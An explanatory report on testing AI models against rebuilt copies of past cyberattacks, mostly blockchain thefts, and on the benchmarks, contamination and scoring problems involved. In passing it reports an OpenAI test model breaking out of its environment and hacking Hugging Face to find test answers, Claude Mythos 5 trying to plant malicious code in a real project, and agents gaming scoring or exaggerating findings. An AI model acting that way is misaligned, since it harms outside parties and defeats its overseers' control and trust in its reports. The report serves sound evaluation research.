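# Re-running AI models on past attacks: what it shows about what the models could have done

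## What is being asked when AI models are re-run on a past attack?

Researchers sometimes rebuild a system as it stood before a theft or break-in and let AI models attack the copy, to learn whether AI could have done what the attackers did. This kind of test is a reconstruction, and its target is the program, network or service that the real attackers hit. Most published reconstructions concern thefts from programs on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns which cryptocurrency. Fewer concern intrusions into company networks.

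One reason to re-run models on past attacks is that outsiders rarely know how an attack came about. In April 2026, two thefts a little over two weeks apart took almost $600 million in cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the forensics firm TRM Labs judged that the attackers appeared to have used AI to pick targets and design the attacks. Natalie Newson, an investigator at the security firm CertiK, says in Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) that it can be difficult to prove AI found a given flaw, and she looks for circumstantial signs instead. CertiK counted 73 incidents in the first half of 2026 in which attackers abused flaws in code at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. The increase is consistent with thieves using AI to search old code, but also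 with thieves running short of easy new targets.

Outsiders cannot inspect the attacker's computer, but they can often build a copy of the target. By running models on the copy, they learn something slightly different from what they wanted to know about the attacker.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is a working attack that abuses it. Many flaws are easy to find but hard to turn into money or access. A patch is a code change that removes a vulnerability, and because it changes the faulty lines, it also shows where the flaw was. A write-up is any public account of how an attack worked, such as a victim's post-mortem, an official advisory or published attack code.

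Patches and write-ups matter here because a model may have read them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, point out that tests built on public vulnerabilities can expose models to earlier advisories, exploits and fixes, which makes prior exposure hard to tell from ability. This is a form of contamination, which means that the answer reaches the model by any route other than the ability being tested. The usual first defence is to use only attacks that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 robbed blockchain programs, took June 2025 as the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models they tested. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, were more cautious and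 accepted only attacks that came after a model's public release, since developers must collect the training data before they release the model.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. This software is called a scaffold (or a harness, in many papers, including Heldt and colleagues'), and the model and scaffold together make an AI agent. Test results measure how well the two work together. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 emulated company networks. The model reached at least one critical machine or file in 3 of them when given expert instructions and an ordinary command line, and in 37 when given a scaffold made for such attacks. The claim that "the model could have done it" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the scaffold.

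### Five claims in one phrase

A reader who hears that AI "could have done" a past theft may take away any of these:

1. A current model can attack a copy of the target.
2. A model available on the day of the attack could have done so.
3. Access to a model would have enabled someone who otherwise could not have carried out the attack.
4. The attackers did in fact use AI.
5. An AI system that did act, acted for a particular reason.

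A reconstruction in its usual form directly tests the claim about current models. Supporting that claim requires a working exploit against a faithful copy, with no leak of the answer. One of the emulated networks is modelled on the 2017 breach of the US credit bureau Equifax, in which attackers entered through a vulnerability made public two months earlier, found passwords stored as plain text, and took data from 48 databases. In a later Anthropic run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax copy in two of five trials without the special scaffold. The model recognised the known vulnerability at once. This is decent evidence about what a 2025 model can do to a network of that design. It isn't evidence about what was possible in 2017, because no such model existed then and because by 2025 the breach had become one of the most discussed in computing history.

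When a model was released only months after the date of the copy it is tested on, the gap is easy to miss. Xiao and colleagues write that more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 "could have been executed autonomously by current AI agents". Their headline figure of $4.6 million in simulated thefts comes from three models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Peng and colleagues list as released on 7 August, 29 September and 24 November 2025. Two programs account for 92% of that sum, and one of them, WebKeyDAO, was attacked in March, before any of the three models was available to the public.

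A re-run supports the stronger claim only if the model, the scaffold and the information supplied all predate the attack. Peng and colleagues' design comes close. The 22 thefts they studied all happened after the release of every model they tested, and their scaffolds were versions from January and February 2026, so the agents existed at the time of the thefts. But they gave the agents their targets, which the thieves had to find for themselves.

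The claim about access concerns uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means at hand. Showing uplift takes a comparison between people who have the model and people who lack it. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* opens with the question of how easily a non-expert with an off-the-shelf agent could attempt a certain kind of theft, but the experiment included no non-experts. Daejun Park and Matt Gleason, who report it, chose the cases and prepared the tools, and the agent worked alone. Heldt and colleagues guard against having their results read as evidence of uplift by stating that "help" in their title means what the AI does by itself, not any improvement in what humans do.

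An agent's ability to carry out an attack on its own is different from its uplift, meaning how much it helps a person carry one out. An agent may rob a copy of the attacked system unaided but add little for a thief if any competent thief could have done the same. It may also fail alone but help a beginner past the one step that had defeated them. A test without human participants can't show whether either is the case. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes a reporter with no coding experience who used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a website plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. No second reporter spent six hours on the task with only a search engine, so the story shows that a beginner using AI models can find such a flaw, but not how much the models contributed.

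Successful re-runs do not settle whether the attackers used AI. If skilled humans could also have managed the attack, a model's success on the copy is about equally likely whether or not they did. Settling the question takes a trace of the AI's use or an admission. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a breach by an automated agent and said that it did not know which model had driven the agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was a model it was testing, which had broken out of its test environment and gone looking for the test's answers. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) sets out the sequence. OpenAI had the records, so nobody needed to rebuild the attack to identify the model.

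The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* applies a much weaker standard. It classes over $1.1 billion of thefts as an AI incident because, it says, AI's involvement "is clear". It cites press coverage but no forensic finding about any particular theft. The text is an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

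Researchers can ask why an AI system acted only once someone has established that it did. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the model did this because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. They returned it to the moment before the attack, changed the summary of its earlier work to include more evidence that the maintainer was real, and let it continue while an offline simulator supplied the replies to its commands. A study like this rebuilds the model's situation, above all what it had been told. Researchers then vary that information and see whether the behaviour changes,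 which gives them evidence about causes that they can't get from a single successful attack on a copy of the target.

### Benchmarks, forensics and an unsettled name

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and its designers often invent the tasks. AISI builds practice networks of this kind, called cyber ranges. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest of them. That is strong evidence of general ability, but no criminal ever attacked that network, so the result doesn't explain a past event. Benchmarks and reconstructions can overlap, because researchers also build benchmarks, such as SCONE-bench, from many reconstructions. The Equifax copy falls between the two, because researchers designed it from public reports of a real network.

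Forensic investigation uses what an attack left behind, such as logs, files and account records, to try to work out what happened. Researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident with an estimated $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's own models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned that relying on these models could weaken the investigation. The researchers used AI as an investigative tool and did not ask it to repeat the attack.

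Researchers can also study what AI could have done without having to rebuild anything themselves. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, reviewed earlier expert assessments and benchmark results and concluded that they had given reason to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. Unlike a re-run, evidence that predates an incident can't be contaminated by write-ups of it. But it is less specific, because it concerns that kind of attack in general, not the particular target.

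The practice has no settled name. The Business Wire announcement of the Equifax work says that a model "replicated" the breach, while Anthropic calls the same test network a high-fidelity simulation. Xiao and colleagues use the term retrospective analysis. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), "reproductions" are ready-made scripts that replay known attacks, which the researchers then use to build tests for AI. So a search for "reproduced exploits" turns up both tests of AI and scripts that involve no AI, and "replicate" can suggest that the model retraced the criminals' steps when it may only have reached the same goal.

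### Why most of the work concerns smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. Smart contracts run exchanges and lending services, and attackers often steal from them. Past attacks on smart contracts are unusually well suited to reconstruction.

In each case, researchers have the exact program that the thieves attacked. Of the 541 past attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, 425 hit contracts with published source code. For the other 116, the blockchain holds only the compiled code, which is hard for people to read.

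Past states are public as well. A blockchain records transactions in numbered batches called blocks, and a researcher can use an archive of those blocks to recover every balance and setting as it stood at any block. Peng and colleagues took their snapshots, exact copies of the target's state, one block before each theft. They explain that a copied contract behaves like the original because every computer on the network computes the same result from the same starting state and transactions. In that sense, the copy differs from the original only in lacking the other people who were using the contract at the time.

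Finally, success is measured in money. The tester checks whether the agent ends up with more than it started with and converts the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where estimating the cost of a vulnerability means guessing how many users it affects and how much repairs would cost. In their data, the amount taken depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time and showed no meaningful correlation with any measure of the attack's complexity, so a larger sum does not necessarily mean a more difficult attack.

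A ready supply of cases also helps. DeFiHackLabs, a community archive, holds 690 replayable attacks, and Huang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues and a16z crypto all drew their cases from it. Sharing a source makes the studies easier to compare, but it also makes much of the field dependent on one public collection of worked answers.

The kinds of theft that cost victims most are poorly suited to reconstruction. The security firm Hacken attributed about 88% of the value stolen in the second quarter of 2026 to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure rather than flaws in contracts, Cointelegraph reported. A copy of a blockchain can't reproduce how a thief deceived an employee. Xiao and colleagues excluded thefts that relied on deception or stolen keys, so their results apply only to attacks that exploited flaws in code.

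Company networks are harder to recreate because, as Singer and colleagues note, firms treat the details as sensitive and publish little. They describe their own networks as a best effort from public sources, so a model's success on these copies depends partly on guesses about the originals. Anthropic, describing the same work, adds that the networks had no active defences and that the researchers had made some of the scaffold's tools with these scenarios in mind.

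The method does not work for biological or chemical incidents. A copied pathogen or poison is as dangerous as the original, whereas robbing a copied contract hurts nobody. The target was people, and nobody can return them to their condition the day before and expose them again. The outcome also depended on doses, air currents and who was in the room, none of which anyone recorded the way a blockchain records balances. And an agent in a sealed computer cannot do the laboratory work, so the question becomes what the model would have added to a person's own skill and equipment, rather than what it can do alone. Researchers can study parts of that with written tests or supervised trials on harmless stand-ins, but neither is a re-run of the incident.

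## How is the target of a past attack rebuilt, and what counts as success?

SCONE-bench is a good worked example because its makers have released both the cases and the software that runs them. Xiao and colleagues built it in two training programmes for AI safety researchers, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and published it in December 2025. It consists of 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025 on the Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

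### From a theft to a test case

The researchers used three language models to exclude thefts by deception or stolen key. Each model read the archived script that replays the theft, searched the web and judged whether the case was in scope. A person decided the cases where they disagreed. The same panel then used the script to identify which contract contained the flaw. A mistake at this step would send an agent to the wrong contract, and the result would look like the agent's failure. As in Peng and colleagues' study, this step also means the agent doesn't have to find the target itself.

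For each case, the software starts a private copy of the blockchain at a chosen block. It gives the agent the contract's source code, its balances and stored settings, and details of the exchanges that trade its tokens. The agent can run commands, edit files and test its attack on the copy repeatedly. It starts with 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's own currency, which in Ether was worth billions of dollars at 2025 prices. This is partly realistic, because thieves have long used lending contracts that make enormous loans to anyone who repays within the same transaction. However, the agent doesn't have to arrange the loan or pay the fee.

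An attempt ends when the agent stops working or after 60 minutes. The software then runs the agent's attack script and checks the balance. A gain of at least 0.1 Ether (a few hundred dollars at 2025 prices), or 0.1 of the equivalent currency on Binance Smart Chain, counts as success. Xiao and colleagues set this minimum so that an agent couldn't succeed by trading on tiny price differences between exchanges, which anyone may do without exploiting a flaw.

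The rule has the advantage of not relying on the agent's own account of what it achieved. But because it measures profit, an agent can pass by exploiting a different flaw from the one the thieves used, or by taking a small fraction of what they took.

Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and the contract counted as solved if any of them worked (the Best@8 score). If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, so a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten would solve a contract 57% of the time. Allowing eight attempts seems fair for smart contracts, since a thief can also rehearse on a private copy, where nobody sees the failures. The same allowance would be more generous for a company network, where failed attempts leave traces and may set off alarms.

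Even an exact snapshot leaves out parts of the real theft. On the live blockchain, other people may notice an attack under way and copy it or take the money first, and the thief must then move the money without getting caught. The researchers also freeze the contract at a time when it was vulnerable and worth robbing, whereas a thief would have had to discover when that was.

### What the totals count

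Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on the full set of 405 contracts. Together, the models solved 207 and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. A contract counted as solved if any model succeeded once, and each model had up to eight attempts, for a maximum of 80 per contract. Many of the thefts were old enough that the models could have read about them in training.

The thefts that came after the models' knowledge cutoffs are therefore more informative. There were 34 of them, according to CyberInsider, and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19. The best single model, Opus 4.5, solved 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after its own, later cutoff. The first version of the study, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, gave a single cutoff of March 2025. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,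 2026) has since used an updated set of 12 thefts from 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them.

The headline figure of $4.6 million adds up the best result for each of the 19 contracts. Two contracts account for most of it, and the larger is FPC. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from its 13 contracts, with about $3.5 million coming from FPC and roughly $200,000 from the other twelve combined.

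Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates because thieves care about money. In their example, FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took three times as much by attacking every pool of funds that the same flaw exposed. A success rate would treat the two runs as equal. This is a reasonable argument for reporting dollars, but the researchers concede that a few outliers dominate the revenue figures. They found that simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months over the year, and a model's place in that trend depends heavily on how it did on one or two contracts that held a lot of money. The number of contracts solved is a steadier guide to ability.

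That number is also the basis for the study's "more than half" claim about the blockchain exploits of 2025, which appears to come from 19 of 34 thefts, or 56%. Those 34 include only thefts after 1 March, on three blockchains, that one archive had collected and that remained after cases of deception and stolen keys were filtered out. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 71%, even if they were a random sample of some larger group. A safer reading would be "around half of the code-based thefts in this archive, once someone has pointed out the contract".

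### Contracts that nobody had robbed

Xiao and colleagues note that their simulated revenue can't be used to calculate profit, because they tested only contracts with a known flaw and a thief would also have to pay to search the rest. On 3 October 2025, they ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 against contracts with no known flaw to estimate that cost.

They began with all 9,437,874 contracts put on Binance Smart Chain in the previous six months. They kept only those that issue a standard kind of token (leaving 73,542), had at least one trade in September (39,000), had public source code (23,500) and had at least $1,000 available for trading (2,849). Each agent had one attempt at each remaining contract.

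Both agents found two flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The arithmetic for each find is then:

- cost: $3,476 ÷ 2 = $1,738
- revenue: $3,694 ÷ 2 = $1,847
- profit: $1,847 − $1,738 = $109

That is a return of about 6% before wages, and it depends on two finds. The larger was worth about $2,500, so the exercise would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either one. The success rate can't be calculated from two finds in 2,849 contracts, because nobody knows how many of the other contracts contain a flaw that the agents missed.

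A real thief could probably have done better. Most of the money spent running the agents went on contracts where they found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers could skip many of these by using simple warning signs. Running costs were also falling, as the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a working exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. Timing mattered even more, since the larger flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held the most money.

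Outsiders soon confirmed that both flaws were real. Four days after the agent found the smaller one, a thief used it to take about $1,000. In the other case, an anonymous volunteer got to the funds first and returned them to their owners. The forward-looking test is stronger evidence of ability than its tiny profit suggests, because the flaws were real and no account of either attack existed when the agents ran. It is weak evidence about the economics of theft, since it shows only that an automated search could roughly pay for itself in late 2025.

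### Rebuilding ordinary software

The old version of the attacked program usually survives, along with an official notice about the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Researchers can install that version to reproduce the flaw. However, no public record shows what was on the company's server when it was attacked, and installing the old program doesn't recreate the victim's settings, its data, the other machines on its network or the people monitoring it.

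Reproducing a known flaw takes a lot of work. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, cite an earlier team that spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, almost ten hours each. The paper's own system, CVE-Genie, uses a group of AI agents and starts from a flaw's CVE entry, the public record that gives it a reference number. One part of the system gathers the source code, the patch and any published notices. Other agents install the vulnerable version, write an exploit and write a program that checks whether the exploit works, while critic agents review the logs. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

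The figure of 428 out of 841 measures how often AI agents could build a test case when they had the patch and, often, instructions for the attack. It is useful to anyone who wants many test cases, but it is weak evidence of what a model could do without help. The completed cases also tend to leave out programs that are awkward to install or need special hardware, regardless of how hard they are to attack. In a pilot on 60 flaws, the model that was best at installing the right software succeeded for only 32, and the system went on to produce valid exploits for 16.

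CVE-Genie's failures show what can go wrong when a target is rebuilt. When installation failed, agents sometimes wrote a simplified imitation of the program and attacked that. Sometimes they installed the latest version, which no longer had the flaw, or assumed that a server was running when it wasn't. Ullah and colleagues designed the critics to catch these errors, as well as agents that planted a vulnerability themselves. Feedback usually fixed small problems in one round, but the imitations persisted even after five. A rebuild of this kind therefore needs a check that can reject it outright.

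Checking programs can be faulty too. For a flaw that crashed a text-processing library, the first version of the checker accepted any output containing the name of the expected error, so a script could have passed by printing that name. After criticism, the agents wrote a version that confirmed that the vulnerable release was installed and that the error came from inside the library.

People can build the cases by hand instead. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues set up 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. They wrote an exploit for each flaw to confirm that an attack was possible, and they reviewed one another's work at every stage. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) assembled 898 cases: 520 from everyday programs and libraries, 185 from V8, the engine that runs web page code in the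 Chrome browser, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

Most of these cases are not strictly past attacks. Researchers rebuild them the same way as real incidents, but reproduce only the flaw. Automated testing tools found many of the flaws in ExploitGym, and researchers looking for rewards found those in BountyBench. Criminals may never have used these flaws, so there may be no real theft to compare with the agent's result. ExploitGym doesn't have a known exploit for every case, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit.

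### What the agent knows, and which flaw it uses

The information testers give an agent can matter as much as how accurately they rebuild the target. In BountyBench, five agents from the first half of 2025 exploited 32.5% to 67.5% of the flaws when they had a description of the flaw and a program to confirm success. When they had to find a flaw in the same systems themselves, they succeeded 0% to 5% of the time. Testers who supply the description are therefore testing a much smaller part of an attack than testers who supply only the target.

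ExploitGym gives the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. The agent must turn that input into an attack that runs the agent's own commands with privileges it shouldn't have. The researchers put a secret code, called a flag, where only such an attack can reach it. They generate a new flag for each run, so a model can't have memorised it.

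Capturing the flag shows that the agent broke in, but not how. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within the two-hour limit, 157 of them through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the intended flaw. In most of the other cases, the agents had found an easier flaw nearby and switched to it. Any capture shows that an AI could have broken into a system, but only a capture through the intended flaw shows that it could have carried out a particular attack. SCONE-bench checks only the balance, so it doesn't make this distinction.

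Wang and colleagues used AI judges to decide which flaw an agent had exploited, and tested two of them against 58 runs that human experts had labelled. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and was too lenient on the other two. Both judges assessed most runs, but only the Claude-based judge assessed Mythos Preview's, so Mythos Preview's 157 may include a few that belong in the other column.

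BountyBench uses a simpler check, requiring an exploit to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. If patching a flaw stops the attack, the attack very probably depended on that flaw. Zhang and colleagues could run this check because they had, or wrote, a patch for every flaw.

All these rules are pass-or-fail, so an agent that gets nine tenths of the way scores the same as one that gets nowhere. Cheng and colleagues describe an alternative, ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University. It divides an attack on V8 into 16 abilities across five levels, the highest of which is full control of the program. To guard against lucky or hard-coded answers, the software repeats the more advanced attacks with the program's memory arranged differently each time. For someone who wants to know whether a model could have completed a real theft, the top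 level is still the one that matters, but the lower levels show how far off the model was.

Modern systems have protections that make a flaw harder to exploit, for example by placing code at unpredictable locations in memory. ExploitGym's main results come from runs with these protections switched off. It also runs V8 outside the browser that normally surrounds it. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard protections on and repeated the cases each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. A success without protections shows that a model understands the flaw well enough to exploit it, but is a poor guide to whether the model could have broken into a properly configured system at the time of the attack.

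### Look-alikes

When even the old software is unavailable, or the attack ran across many machines, researchers build something that resembles the target. Wiz, a cloud-security company, and Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, built ten websites for *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. They modelled each site on a real hack, for instance of a bank, an airline or a company that registers web addresses, and hid a flag in it. An experienced human tester first solved all ten to confirm that they were solvable.

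Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine challenges. Counting failed runs, six cost less than a dollar per success and the other three cost between one and ten dollars. The agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs on those three, but Wiz Research and Irregular counted them as solved, reasoning that an attacker can cheaply try again.

A site like this reproduces the type of mistake but leaves out most of the places that didn't contain it. When the testers pointed the agents at the whole web domain that hosted the challenges, instead of at one site, the agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The flag also helps the agents by showing them when they have succeeded. Without one, they tended to exaggerate minor findings. In one run, an agent got its flag from the testers' own database, which they had left open by accident.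 This was a success under the scoring rule, even though the agent had not attacked the website.

The same team also tried an agent on a real incident at one of Wiz's customers, where an intruder had got in through a server that seemed to show only a blank error page. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely for hidden pages and, in about five minutes, found the way in, an administration page that still had its default password. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent started with three leads from an earlier search and stuck to them, while the human had watched it fail and started afresh. It is also a single case, with an agent from 2025, but it required the kind of searching that a simplified copy of a target removes.

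The copy of the Equifax network by Singer and colleagues is more ambitious because it reproduces a whole sequence of steps, from two web servers to the databases behind them. In the run they describe in detail, Claude Sonnet 4 with the special scaffold broke into one web server, could get no further from there, tried the other, and followed the criminals' route. The scaffold could empty all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

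The number of successes depends on how success is defined. The scaffold's 37 successes out of 40 count every network where it reached a critical machine or file in at least one of five trials. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, and it collected everything of value on only 9, even when the five trials are pooled. The definition also matters for the Equifax copy. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded there without the special scaffold, but the run that Anthropic presents in detail lists data from "2+" of the 48 databases.

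The copy is also much emptier than a real company's network. Singer and colleagues' largest networks have 50 machines, so a copy with 48 databases has hardly any room for machines that played no part in the breach. The real attackers had to find the valuable machines among the rest. The copy's lack of defenders matters less for Equifax than for other companies, because Equifax wasn't actively watching for data leaving its network. At a company with an alert security team, defenders could determine whether the attack succeeds.

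The most explicit rules for limiting guesswork in a look-alike come from a neighbouring field. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuild incidents in which AI agents themselves did harm, such as deleting a company's database. They require every element of a rebuild to come from the incident report or a primary source. Where a detail is missing, the builder must use a neutral default and mark it as such, and may not add hints or pressure that could steer the agent. They also check the reports before building anything. Of 253 incident records, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, date or model name, and two contradicted their own sources.

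## How can the answer leak into the test?

Even a perfect copy of the target makes a poor test if the agent has access to accounts of how the attack worked, which the real attackers did not have. A model that researchers test a year later may have several such accounts in its training data, and it may be able to look up more while it works.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort these leaks by the precaution that each one gets past. The obvious precaution is to keep the test questions secret. This stops a model from memorising the questions, but it does nothing about a model that has read the documents behind them, or one that finds the answer during the test. Their taxonomy has five types, and each gets past the usual precaution against the type above it:

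| Type | What reaches the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, in the training data | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone made the item | Choosing sources the model can't have read, or items that need several sources combined |
| Temporal | The outcome of the event the model is supposed to work out | Using events from after the model's training |
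| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Changing the details and checking that the score holds up |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolating the agent and reading the record of what it did |

Someone has to document a theft before it can become a test case, so reconstructions are open to derivative contamination from the start. Angulo and colleagues list cybersecurity, law and clinical genomics among the fields where this problem is endemic. For past attacks, derivative contamination largely overlaps with temporal contamination, because the attack and most of the writing about it date from the same few weeks. The usual cutoff rule therefore prevents much of both. Direct contamination tends to come later. Xiao and colleagues have released SCONE-bench, so future models may train on its test cases.

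Whether a model's prior knowledge counts as contamination also depends on what the tester claims to measure. A description of the flaw invalidates a test of whether the model can find it, but not a test of whether the model can exploit it.

### Write-ups and patches in the training data

A dispute over the benchmark EVMbench shows how hard it is to remove the effect of what a model has already read. OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm released the benchmark in February 2026 to test whether agents can detect, patch and exploit flaws in smart contracts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 flaws from 40 audits, most of them public contests in which reviewers compete to find mistakes in a contract. Although the flaws come from audits rather than thefts, the benchmark has the same weakness as reconstructions of past attacks, because the answers are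 public. The agents had no web access.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that blocking web access doesn't remove what a model learned from audit reports in training. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 at May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 at August 2025, so both were probably trained on many of the reports. The benchmark's files contain a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find the files and leave them out of future training data. But a marker added in 2026 can't affect models that already exist, and it doesn't keep the original audit reports, which are still public, out of future training data.

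OpenZeppelin is preparing its own AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such benchmarks. Its point about the dates still holds, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the scores. One of OpenAI's results suggests that memory was not the main cause of the scores. The agents did best at exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, and less well at detecting them. An agent reciting audit reports should have done well at detection, which is scored on naming the flaws listed in those reports. This evidence is weak, though, because agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw, which could also explain the lower detection scores.

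OpenZeppelin then checked some of the cases dated after August 2025, which models were least likely to have memorised. It judged that at least four of the supposedly serious flaws couldn't be exploited. Cases recent enough to be free of contamination may still have errors in their answer keys that nobody has had time to correct. Reconstructions of real thefts have an advantage because the theft proves that the flaw was exploitable.

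A model that hasn't read about a flaw may still have read about a closely related one. Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the then unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to find a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers. Anthropic announced that the model had also written, on its own, an exploit that gave an outsider without a password full control of the machine. The model can't have learned of the flaw from the patch, because the flaw was reported to FreeBSD on 19 March and patched on 25 March, according to Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026).

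However, there was an older patch. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), the faulty code came from the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed its version in 2007, but FreeBSD adopted the code the following year without the fix. The post concludes that Mythos Preview had the 2007 fix in its training data and that the model's discovery was "actually just retrieval".

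The training data plausibly included the old fix, since developers collect public code on a huge scale. But flyingpenguin has not seen the training data, and no test shows that the model drew on that fix. A simpler explanation is that the model recognised a common type of flaw without any memory of MIT's code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the flaw as a textbook buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold. Models have probably seen that pattern many times. Under the taxonomy, this would be distributional contamination, if it is contamination at all.

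Results from the security company AISLE fit the simpler explanation somewhat better. flyingpenguin reports that all eight freely downloadable models AISLE tested, including a very small one, detected the FreeBSD flaw. A small model is more likely to have learned a common type of mistake than to have retained one obscure change from 2007. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, AISLE had far less success with a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system.

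Carlini replied to flyingpenguin by email in April. He confirmed that Mythos Preview had found the flaw, using a scaffold he had written and pointed at FreeBSD, and that it had written the exploit in a separate scaffold. He also argued that Anthropic had presented the exploit, not the detection, as the achievement. His reply, as the post reports it, doesn't address the 2007 fix, but his point about the exploit limits how much the fix could explain, because MIT's change would have shown where the mistake was but not how to use it to take control of a FreeBSD machine.

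According to the post, an outside team, Calif.io, got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to produce two working exploits in about four hours. This was three days after FreeBSD published its notice of the flaw. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw once someone had described it, but it can't show whether the model would have found the flaw itself.

The age of the leaked information matters more than how the leak is classified when judging what an AI could have done. MIT's fix had been public for 19 years when Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw, so a human attacker could have used it too. If the model did retrieve the fix, its discovery was less original but would have been just as useful to a criminal. A write-up of a theft, by contrast, couldn't have helped an AI carry out that theft, because it didn't exist until the theft was over.

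### A wrong or blurred cutoff

Testing only on attacks after the training cutoff works if the testers have the right date. The first version of the study by Xiao and colleagues, as quoted in the link collection skybrian-links, applied a single cutoff of 1 March 2025 to all ten models. Opus 4.5 solved 17 of the 34 contracts robbed after that date and took $4.5 million in simulated funds. But its training data ran about three months later than the other models', so the data could have included reports of that spring's thefts. For Opus 4.5, the revised version counts only thefts after 1 June. On those, the model solved 13 of 20 contracts and took $3.7 million.

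The correction lowered the number of successes but raised the success rate from 50% to 65%. If Xiao and colleagues removed the earlier thefts and kept the rest of the data, Opus 4.5 had solved 4 of the 14 removed contracts, or 29%. If reading about those thefts had helped it much, it should have done better on them than on the later ones, but it did worse. With so few contracts, the difference could be chance, and the earlier ones may have been harder. Some answers may still have leaked, but contamination is unlikely to have produced most of the original result.

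The combined total for the three leading models, 19 of 34 contracts, didn't change. It includes thefts between March and June, which are fair tests for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5. The total avoids this problem only if GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved each contract it counts from those months, and took as much from each as the total assumes.
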